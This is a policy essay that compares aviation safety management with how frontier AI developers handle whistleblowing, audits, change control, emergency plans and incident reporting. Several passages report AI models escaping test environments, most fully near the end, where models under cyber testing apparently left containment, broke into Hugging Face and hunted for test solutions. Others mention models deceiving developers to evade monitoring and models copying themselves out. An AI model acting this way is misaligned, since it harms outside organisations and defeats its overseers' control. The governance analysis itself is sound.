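California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger that the company's activities create through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

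The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a problem may not be covered. But it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. The monthly updates serve the same purpose as the feedback European airlines must give their staff.

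Company policies have improved partly because of disputes. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings when those routes fail.

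OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

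Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps promises like these. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that a memo to the board about weak security was part of the reason, which the company denied. Whistleblower cases often depend on the employer's motive, which is why the directive puts the burden of proof on the employer.

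### Accusing the employer and admitting a mistake

Whistleblower law is designed for employees who discover something their company would prefer to hide, while just culture is designed for employees who make a mistake the company needs to know about. The recitals of the EU's whistleblower directive acknowledge this difference, mentioning that EU aviation rules also protect workers who report their own honest mistakes.

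Suppose an engineer sets up a test for a new model and forgets to disconnect the test environment from the internet. The next morning she sees that the model has sent two harmless requests to an outside website. She disconnects it before anyone else notices. The company needs to know, because colleagues may be using the same template for their own tests. But she would be reporting her own mistake, not wrongdoing by her employer.

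| Situation | EU aviation regulation | Whistleblower Directive | Senate Bill 53 | Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee tells the authority that the company is breaking safety law | Protects the employee | Protects the employee | Protects the employee if managing critical safety risks is part of the job | Lists non-retaliation as an indicator |
| An employee tells the company about their own honest mistake | Protects the employee, with two exceptions | No protection for the mistake itself | No protection for the mistake itself | Does not mention it |
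| The report names a colleague who made an honest mistake | Protects the colleague too | Keeps the name confidential during the investigation, but allows discipline | No protection | Does not mention it |

Neither the published frameworks nor the Code gives engineers the protection that Article 16 gives pilots. Anthropic's protection for people who report breaches of its policy comes closest, since someone could report their own breach, but it covers the act of reporting and doesn't specify what the company may do about the breach. The Code offers companies a similar reassurance in a recital, under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but signatories don't have to give their staff the same reassurance.

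AI engineers hold no licence that an authority could suspend, and prosecutors have shown little interest in them. They still need protection when they report mistakes, because they can lose their jobs, promotions or valuable shares. Computer logs may reveal a mistake whether or not anyone admits to it, but they may not show its cause. Recorded flight data, for example, showed eleven take-offs at the wrong speed but not that the weights were arriving late. Similarly, a log would show two requests to a website, but the engineer could explain that the template leaves the connection open by default.

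A harder problem is deciding which mistakes count as honest. Airlines can compare a pilot's conduct with standard procedures and years of shared training. AI developers are still working out their procedures, so two managers could reasonably disagree about whether an engineer who switched off a monitor to save computing power was careless or reckless. Each aviation company sets out the details in internal rules after consulting its staff. An AI developer could do the same, starting with the cases its engineers consider most likely.

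Some developers may already treat their engineers this way. Software companies, notably Google, have long held "blameless postmortems", in which a team reconstructs a failure without looking for someone to blame. But each company can drop this custom. An airline can't drop just culture after an embarrassing incident, and its pilots can complain to a national body if it tries. An AI engineer has no such body, so she has to guess how her manager will react before deciding whether to mention the connection.

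## Who checks the system before the regulator does?

The engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet may keep quiet, and some problems go unreported because nobody notices them. A company therefore also needs people who look for problems. In an SMS, this is called safety assurance. An airline has to check whether staff follow its procedures and whether those procedures make flying safer. AI developers test their models heavily, but their published policies contain much less about checking the company itself.

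### How an airline audits itself

Point ORO.GEN.200 of the EU's rules requires every air operator to have a function that monitors compliance. This function must include a "feedback system of findings to the accountable manager" (quoted by the training company Sassofia, 2019), so that the company corrects the problems its auditors find.

EASA's guidance *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system* describes how to organise compliance monitoring. The operator appoints a compliance monitoring manager, who has direct access to the accountable manager, every part of the company and, where necessary, its contractors. The heads of flight operations and the other operating departments can't hold this post. Auditors may come from inside or outside the company, but they may not audit work they are responsible for. At an operator with 20 or fewer staff, the accountable manager can usually hold the post.

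EASA's sample form for small operators records the root cause of a finding, the person who must correct the problem and the deadline. The compliance monitoring manager closes the report only after verifying the correction.

Suppose the airline whose crews mistyped take-off weights wants to know whether both pilots now calculate the speeds separately. The manual is up to date, and every pilot has signed to confirm reading it. An auditor rides in the cockpit for ten departures and on four of them sees the second pilot copy the first pilot's figures. The pilots have no time for two calculations because the ground-handling contractor still sends the final weight after the cut-off time. The head of ground operations gets a month to fix the delay.

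That audit shows whether crews follow the procedure. To learn whether the procedure works, the airline has to look at the flights on which both pilots calculated separately. If the recorded speeds are still wrong as often as before, the control is weak and reminding crews won't help. ORO.GEN.200 also covers this second test. The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, the British copy of the rule, requires operators to take actions against risks and "verify their effectiveness".

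In the United States, sections 5.71 to 5.75 of the federal rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), link these checks into a cycle. Under section 5.71, the company collects data from audits, monitoring, investigations and confidential staff reports. Under section 5.73, it must use the data to assess its safety performance against its objectives and identify any controls that don't work. It then puts those controls through risk management again, as it would a new hazard, and section 5.75 requires it to correct the deficiencies it has found.

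The accountable executive must take part in reviews of safety performance and direct action when it is poor. In Europe, EASA expects larger operators to have a safety review board for this purpose, chaired by the accountable manager.

Part 5 of the US rules is less strict than EASA's guidance about who does the checking. It requires audits, but it does not require auditors to be independent of the work they audit or set how often audits must happen. Under either set of rules, the auditor may also be a company employee whose career could be affected by the findings. Authorities therefore inspect the auditors too. Inspectors using the *Compliance Monitoring System audit checklist* (2026) from North Macedonia's CAA check whether an operator has enough compliance staff, whether those staff report directly to the accountable manager and how the operator keeps them independent.

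### The yearly Framework assessment

The Code's nearest equivalent is the Framework assessment in Measure 1.3. A signatory must carry one out every 12 months, counting from the release of its model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and serious incidents or near misses. An incident involving a similar model can count, so a signatory may have to reassess its framework after an incident at another company.

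To assess adequacy, the signatory considers whether its processes suit the risks from its models, both now and over the next 12 months of expected development and use. To assess adherence, it must cover any departures from the framework since the last assessment and the reasons for them. If further departures are likely, it must write a remediation plan. An honest assessment therefore lists the company's own breaches, much like an airline's file of audit findings.

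Measure 1.3 doesn't specify who does the assessment, so the team that wrote the framework could also judge it. The signatory doesn't have to send the result to the AI Office. Under Measure 1.4, it must send the framework and each update, with a changelog explaining what changed and why. It can keep the list of breaches internal unless the AI Office requests it.

The larger difference is in checking whether controls work. A company can often judge on paper that a process is appropriate. Suppose its framework requires staff who see a serious alert to call a named executive within 30 minutes. The assessment might find that this rule suits the risk and that nobody has broken it, but only because there has been no serious alert. A drill at two in the morning would show whether anyone answers the phone. Measure 1.3 allows signatories to run such drills but does not clearly require them.

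The Code requires such tests for the safeguards on a model. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluations must establish how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have got around them, and how likely they are to weaken. The testing must include deliberate attacks. The Code's security rules also list periodic tests of staff integrity to protect against insiders. They list regular reviews by outside security experts only for companies whose own expertise is inadequate, and the company is normally the first to judge whether it is.

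### Internal audit "if available"

Measure 8.1 requires every signatory to make somebody responsible for assurance. But its list of the parts of the company that should share the work includes an internal audit function only "if available", and the same condition applies to outside auditors.

A signatory with no internal auditors can therefore give the job to someone else without necessarily breaching the measure. An EU airline has no such choice, and even a firm with two helicopters must have someone who monitors compliance.

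The Code is stronger in one respect, because assurance goes to the people who supervise the executives. An airline's compliance monitoring manager reports to the accountable manager, who may be the person most eager to start a new route. If auditors at an AI developer found that the chief executive had rushed a launch past its safety checks, they could report it to the people who supervise the chief executive.

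### What companies promise to check

Companies had begun writing reviews into their frameworks before the Code's duties became enforceable. Google DeepMind promised in its September 2025 version to update the framework at least once a year, after assessing its own adherence, in terms very close to Measure 1.3. OpenAI promised in its April 2025 framework to review at least once a year whether the framework was still sufficient. Microsoft's 2025 framework came under the internal audit and board oversight that a large listed company already has.

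Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes more detailed promises about outside checks. The company will "regularly" review its own implementation, though the policy doesn't specify who will do this or how often. About once a year it will also commission a third party to review whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. That reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report and that the company published it on time. The reviewer would not assess whether the report was right, because the policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

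The policy has a separate procedure in which outside experts check the substance of a Risk Report. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and publish their view of its reasoning, including any disagreements. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of experts. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

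At first this review was required only if the Trust requested it, or if a report covered a model past the AI research threshold and the public version left out information that readers needed to judge the risk. The company's plan for that threshold calls for outside review of Risk Reports in general. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, so the next report, due by February, should show how the company interprets that commitment.

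In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside organisation, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

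This is more than an airline's auditors would publish, and it shows that a reviewer with good access can disagree in public. But METR's review was slow, appearing on 5 November, nearly three months after the report, and within days Anthropic was assessing a newer model. An airline can usually still act on a late audit because it will be flying the same aircraft the next year.

Anthropic has also tested at least one safeguard in the way that safety assurance requires. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated attack system, compared the results with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September, and declared the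 goal met in October. Anthropic had published the goal in advance, but it also judged the result itself. GovAI similarly found Anthropic's new reporting as a whole valuable but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

### When a company departs from its own text

The best-documented departures from safety frameworks are those that companies report themselves. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in October 2024 it found it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months in response to the missed deadline.

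The company had a reason to change the rule, since rushed teams test badly. But changing the rule and correcting the fault look alike to an auditor reading the records. An airline may also rewrite a procedure that its staff keep breaking, but only if the new version still meets the regulations. For most of their history, developers' frameworks have had no comparable minimum to meet.

A company can also change a rule just before it has to comply with it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed came mainly from large numbers of users getting round safeguards, not from employees stealing a model. That may well be correct, but even if it were wrong, an adherence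 check on launch day would have found nothing to report.

The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause, drew a harsher accusation from Zvi, who wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally, but that the changes were right and some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but it doesn't help people who had already relied on the promise to pause.

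Other companies have faced accusations from outside:

- **Google, 2025.** Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety testing. Google had published a first account about three weeks after the release. It told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.
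- **OpenAI, 2026.** The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also work alone for long periods.

In both cases, the public had only an accusation and a denial to go on. OpenAI's case is more awkward because the company wrote the sentence, interpreted it and applied it to its own product. An independent auditor could have pointed out the ambiguity before the release.

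The most serious recorded lapse may be one that Anthropic disclosed in its own Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models for 11 months. Anthropic also lowered the verdict it had given in February. Its policy requires each report to describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from the previous account, and the requirement worked in this case.

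It also took a long time. Under EASA's guidance, operators should monitor contracted work as well as their own, and a routine monthly sample of the contractors' traffic could have shown that no classifier had screened it. The red-teaming described above would not have found this gap, because it only tests how well a filter resists attack in channels where the filter is running.

### What an outside tester can find

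Besides giving evaluators access to models already on the market, the Code involves external evaluators in the full assessment, including the one before release. Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed. The second applies if the signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

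The signatory chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in the Model Report. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, adequate information security and, if they will see trade secrets, an agreement to protect that information. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory, which may not control their conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent, which could matter in a field with few testers and few customers.

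Evaluators should get much the same resources as the company's own testing teams, including earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. They should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal activity. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Any available evaluator reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, but the evaluators control publication.

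With this access, an outsider can discover that the company has underestimated its model, but most of the failures described in this section were not failures of a model.

| What has gone wrong | Outside test of the model | Audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into networks that the company thought were safe from it | Likely to find it | Might notice that the company's own tests were weak |
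| Determined users can get past a filter | Likely to find it | Unlikely to find it |
| Nobody switched the filter on for contractors | Unlikely to find it, because testers use the access they are given | Likely to find it by sampling traffic |
| Staff skip the light tests at trigger points | Can't find it | Finds it in the records |
| A manager softened a warning before it reached the board | Can't find it | May find it by interviewing staff and comparing drafts |

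Under the UK CAA's *AMC2 145.A.200(a)(6) Management system*, aircraft maintenance companies have to run independent audits that check whether their procedures meet the regulation and whether staff follow them. Auditors also examine samples of finished work, because a mechanic can complete every form and still leave a bolt loose. A model evaluation resembles a very thorough version of this last check. Without the other two checks, it can detect a fault in the model but not that staff have stopped following a safety procedure.

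A signatory could commission further external checks, since Measure 8.1 allows for external assurance "as appropriate". Anthropic's yearly procedural review is a partial example. But a signatory can satisfy Appendix 3.5 for every model it releases without an outsider interviewing its staff about how they use the framework.

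## What else does aviation require: hazard identification, indicators, control of changes, emergency plans and training?

Auditors can check staff only against the company's instructions. In aviation, those instructions also cover how to look for hazards, what to measure, when a change needs a review and who takes charge in an emergency. The US safety management rules (eCFR text of August 2026) have a short section on each of these subjects. An AI counterpart counts as present if the Code requires signatories to have it, partial if the Code or some companies cover only some of it, and missing otherwise.

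### Finding hazards

Before a US airline looks for hazards in a new procedure, it has to describe the procedure: its purpose, its steps, the conditions crews will use it in, the people and equipment it needs, and how it connects with other organisations' work. For the mistyped take-off weights, the connection with other organisations matters most, because the ground-handling contractor supplied the late figures. If the airline finds a hazard that the contractor could fix, it must tell the contractor.

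Signatories of the Code must always assess the four specified risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation). They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues' examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health and animal welfare. Signatories have to consider near misses, monitoring results and any warnings from the AI Office. They then write scenarios of how each risk could arise, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

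This search covers far more subjects than the companies' own frameworks do, but it discards more of what it finds than an airline's search would. A risk stays on the list only if it meets the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, whereas an airline records a hazard even if it could hurt only one mechanic. The test template that leaves an internet connection open would not qualify as a systemic risk. It could count as a source of one, because the Code lists weak infrastructure security as a source, but only if the people identifying risks hear about it.

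The companies describe only loosely how they identify hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method. The frameworks therefore cover hazard identification only partly, whereas the Code includes it.

The Code's safety chapter contains no firm duty to warn others about a hazard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how they use the agreement.

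### Indicators and targets

The airline's count of mismatched take-off speeds per thousand departures is what ICAO calls a safety performance indicator, and a goal of halving that rate within a year would be a target. The US rules don't use these terms, but they require safety objectives, which they define as measurable goals or desirable outcomes.

The Code does not require such indicators or targets. Its risk tiers are measurable, but they mainly measure the model. A developer's models could stay below every tier while its staff took longer each month to answer serious alerts, and the Code would not require the company to track the delay or set a limit for it.

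Anthropic has the nearest equivalent in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. In October 2026 these included automating its investigations of cyberattacks on some of its products by January 2027 and broadly tightening security by July 2027. The company logs what happens to each goal. In May, for example, it moved the deadline for two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic improvements first. Under Anthropic's policy, the goals are "not hard commitments", although the company will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it.

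Most of the goals are projects to finish rather than indicators to monitor over time. Anthropic took one goal off the list after its automated attacks on its biological weapons filters had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 tests. An airline would be more likely to keep the measure, repeat the tests for each new filter and look for a decline.

Anthropic also retired its main goal for alignment (making models behave as intended) while it considers which goals work best. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data, which had been part of that goal, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but routine checks can be the first to detect a change even if they have never found anything new.

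xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted requests answered is closer to an aviation indicator, because the company can measure it again for every model. Across the industry, the element is partial at best.

### Reviewing a change before it happens

US airlines must apply risk management to new systems, revised systems and new operating procedures. Before introducing a precaution, they must judge whether it will make the risk acceptable. ICAO's guidance extends the review to changes in the company itself, such as a restructuring, the loss of key staff or a large change in staff numbers.

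For a deliberate change to a model on the market, such as the network-scanning tool, the Code is about as strict as aviation, because the company must do the assessment first. If the company gave the tool only to its own researchers, it would not have to do the assessment first. It still could not use a model whose risks it had judged unacceptable, but if the change undermined its earlier justification, it would only have to update the Model Report within a reasonable time.

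Changes to the company are harder to catch. If the developer halves the team that answers alerts at night, that could justify an early Framework assessment, but the manager who makes the cut may see it as a budget decision and not ask for one. Even if someone does, no rule requires the assessment to finish before the staff leave.

Under its policy, Anthropic handles such changes mostly by disclosing them in later Risk Reports. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan closer to aviation practice, in which its security team would review every infrastructure change, but it called the plan non-binding. A review before a change is the natural time to check whether existing filters cover a new group of users, such as the contractors whose conversations Anthropic's filters missed.

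Management of change is partial: present for models on the market, and largely missing for the organisation that runs them.

### Planning for an emergency

An airline that needs emergency procedures must have a plan, approved by its accountable executive, that sets out who takes charge and what each employee does. The plan should settle in advance, for example, who calls the hospitals and who speaks to the families after a crash. It must also fit the plans of the organisations the airline works with, such as airports.

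A developer might have to deal with stolen model weights, a model running outside the developer's control, or a wave of attacks by people using its product. The Code contains parts of a response to each. It has a rule on recalling models, puts executives in charge of managing the response to serious incidents, and calls for a security team to watch for intrusions and handle response and recovery. The developer must also keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights.

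No measure requires the company to combine these parts into one plan, rehearse it, or agree with cloud providers and governments on what each would do. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but this requirement does not establish who will act. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published, a limit that aviation doesn't face.

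Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared developers' frameworks with the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The core of the frameworks matched prevention and monitoring. For response, they suggest that companies restrict access to dangerous models, that cloud providers cut off computing power to a model that is copying itself, and that companies call on outside experts vetted in advance. For recovery, they recommend blameless investigations and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. China already has official guidance for generative AI services that covers all four phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. This guidance resembles an aviation emergency plan more closely than anything in the Code does.

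Companies can act quickly without a public plan. Google paused Gemini's image generation of people in February 2024 after problems with the results, and OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters immediately after its incident in 2026. But in both cases the company could solve most of the problem by switching off its own systems. If thieves had copied a model's weights, the company would have needed help from other organisations.

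Emergency planning is partial, and coordination with outside bodies is its weakest part. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", but the governance commitments in version 3.4 omit this. The work may continue under the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, which covers its response to safety incidents. METR (2025) included a heading for incident readiness in a sample framework based on the Code, so a signatory can easily add such a plan to its own framework.

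### Training staff and telling them why

Under the US rules, everyone with safety duties in the SMS, from the accountable executive to front-line employees, must be trained until they are competent, and must stay competent. The Code has much narrower training provisions. It lists training on recognising and reporting insider threats, which include an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company. It also sets standards for the people who evaluate models, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, but these are job qualifications rather than training for staff in general.

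That leaves out people whose decisions can start or prevent an assessment. For example, a product manager who adds a network-scanning tool has to recognise it as a material change, yet the Code doesn't require anyone to teach managers what a material change is. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included educating employees about insider risk, but the governance commitments in its current policy don't mention training.

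An airline must tell employees about the hazards relevant to their work and explain why it has introduced or changed a procedure. Under the Code, explaining the framework to staff is only an optional sign of a healthy risk culture, and companies don't have to share the framework's changelogs with them.

Anthropic goes further, promising to give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. Few airlines would share so much of their reasoning about their worst risks. But these reports provide only part of safety communication, because a long report on catastrophic risk doesn't replace short bulletins about everyday hazards. An engineer could read a whole report without learning that the test template she uses every week leaves the internet connection open.

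### Keeping records

Documentation is the element that the Code covers best, and some of its retention periods are longer than those in US aviation.

| Record | US aviation rules | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and safeguards | As long as the safeguard remains relevant | Descriptions of evaluations and safety mitigations: at least 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Results of monitoring, audits and investigations | At least 5 years | Serious incidents: at least 5 years from the incident or the record, whichever is later |
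| Each person's training | As long as the person works there | No stated period |
| Safety messages to staff | At least 24 months | No stated period |
| Key decisions about risk | Kept with the risk assessments | No stated period |

The ten-year rule also covers detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of how the company has built it into products. Documentation is therefore present, except for a gap in the last row. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk, but they may leave the information scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks. The reasons for releasing a model go into the Model Report, but a decision not to reassess a new tool might be recorded only in a chat message between two people who have since left. Samwald and colleagues warn of a similar danger with serious incidents, where information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented"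 by the time a company learns of the event.

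## What must be reported after an incident, to whom and how fast?

EU aviation law requires airlines and many of their staff to report events that could have hurt someone, even if nobody was hurt. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which have already done harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers. Lawyers still disagree about whether either company had to report this to the EU.

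### What an airline has to send

Regulation 376/2014 covers the reporting of "occurrences", which are safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or people, or could do so if not corrected, and it protects the people who report them. Regulation 2015/1018 lists the occurrences that must be reported in five annexes, which cover flying, technical faults and maintenance, air traffic services, aerodromes and ground handling, and simpler aircraft such as gliders. Many of these events usually end without harm. For example, crews must report an abandoned take-off, a bird strike, or an automatic instruction to climb or descend away from another aircraft.

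The list also includes wrong entries, such as a mistyped take-off weight, in equipment that calculates the aircraft's performance. Crews must report such an entry if it endangered the aircraft or could have done so. That covers the eleven take-offs at the wrong speed. It less clearly covers the first officer's own error, because the captain caught it before departure. But even if the airline treats that report as voluntary, it must pass on the details when they may involve an actual or potential safety risk.

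A person has 72 hours to report an event, and the airline then has 72 hours from when it learns of the event to notify the authority, so the authority may wait up to six days. If the airline's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, the airline must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original report. The final results are normally due within three months.

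Most airlines report to the authority of the country that certified them, and organisations that EASA approves report to EASA. Each report carries a risk rating, which the authority checks against a common European scheme and can change. Countries copy their reports into a European Central Repository. An analyst in one country could use it to find that airlines from three others had all received late weight figures from the same ground-handling contractor, which none of those three countries would have noticed alone. National authorities also monitor whether an airline's remedy works, and publish a safety review at least once a year.

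Anyone involved in an aviation accident or serious incident must also immediately notify an investigation authority that is independent of the regulator. In aviation law, a serious incident is an event that nearly became an accident, such as a near collision, whereas in the AI Act the term means that harm has occurred.

### What a developer has to send

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must cover possible corrective measures.

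Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this. A developer has to decide whether the harm was serious and whether its model led to it, whereas an airline can look up its case in a list.

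Neither article gives a deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the Code does, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory may miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

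The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model concerned and the evidence that it was involved. It also gives the signatory's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The analysis of causes can follow later. The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with no limit on how long that may take, and must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

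Three of the four deadlines repeat those in Article 73 of the Act, and the Code added the five-day deadline. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission has drafted separate guidance and a separate form for it. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a non-destructive intrusion doesn't qualify. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which sets the form of a report but can't widen the duty to report.

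| | EU aviation | The AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An event that endangered, or could have endangered, an aircraft or people | Harm of a listed kind; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who must report | Listed groups of staff, and their organisation | The provider of the model |
| First report | Within 72 hours by the person, then within 72 hours by the organisation | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
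| Follow-up | Preliminary analysis within 30 days where there is a safety risk | Update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | Normally within three months of the original report | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Near misses | Reportable in their own right | Inform the company's risk assessment; appear in a report only as background to a serious incident |
| Recipient | National authority or EASA | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
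| Shared database | European Central Repository | None required |
| Authority's analysis | Checks the risk rating, follows up remedies and looks for trends nationally and across the EU | No fixed procedure |

The Code's deadlines are not obviously slower than aviation's. A signatory must report a serious breach within five days, while a pilot and an airline together have up to six days to report a near collision. The two systems differ more in which events are never reported to the authority.

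### Near misses

If aviation's definition applied, the company whose model sent two requests to an outside website would have to report them, because they could easily have been harmful. The AI Office might then learn that another developer had made the same mistake with the same software, and warn other developers.

Under the Code, her company uses the near miss in its own risk assessment, and the AI Office would hear of it only if a serious incident followed. The report on that incident must include any patterns from monitoring that the company can reasonably connect to it, such as data on near misses.

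Aviation's approach would be difficult to copy in full. Its list of reportable events rests on decades of accidents, from which investigators learned which small events tend to come before large ones. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and a duty to report anything that "could have" caused harm might cover millions of conversations in which a model gave poor advice. Even the staff of NASA's voluntary system, who have a much better idea of what to look for, have thousands of reports to read each month. A central file of ways in which models have escaped their tests would also be an attractive target for theft.

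These arguments favor a short list of reportable events. It could include any case in which a model acted on a system outside its test environment, or in which a required safeguard was off for a whole group of users. Judging by the companies' disclosures, such cases are probably rare enough that reports wouldn't overwhelm the AI Office, and developers could identify them without estimating harm.

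*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the bill's incident categories require actual harm, but one applies without it, when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Aviation occurrence reporting also covers events that cause no harm.

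### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wrote in a blog post that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose agent it was, although its co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a frontier lab, according to DW. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face alerted the authorities.

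OpenAI disclosed the following week that the agent was its own. Models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had left their closed environment without human direction and searched for the solutions to the test. Two OpenAI employees gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. METR published an investigation on 26 August. No law required an independent accident report, and METR's investigation is the closest the case has had to one.

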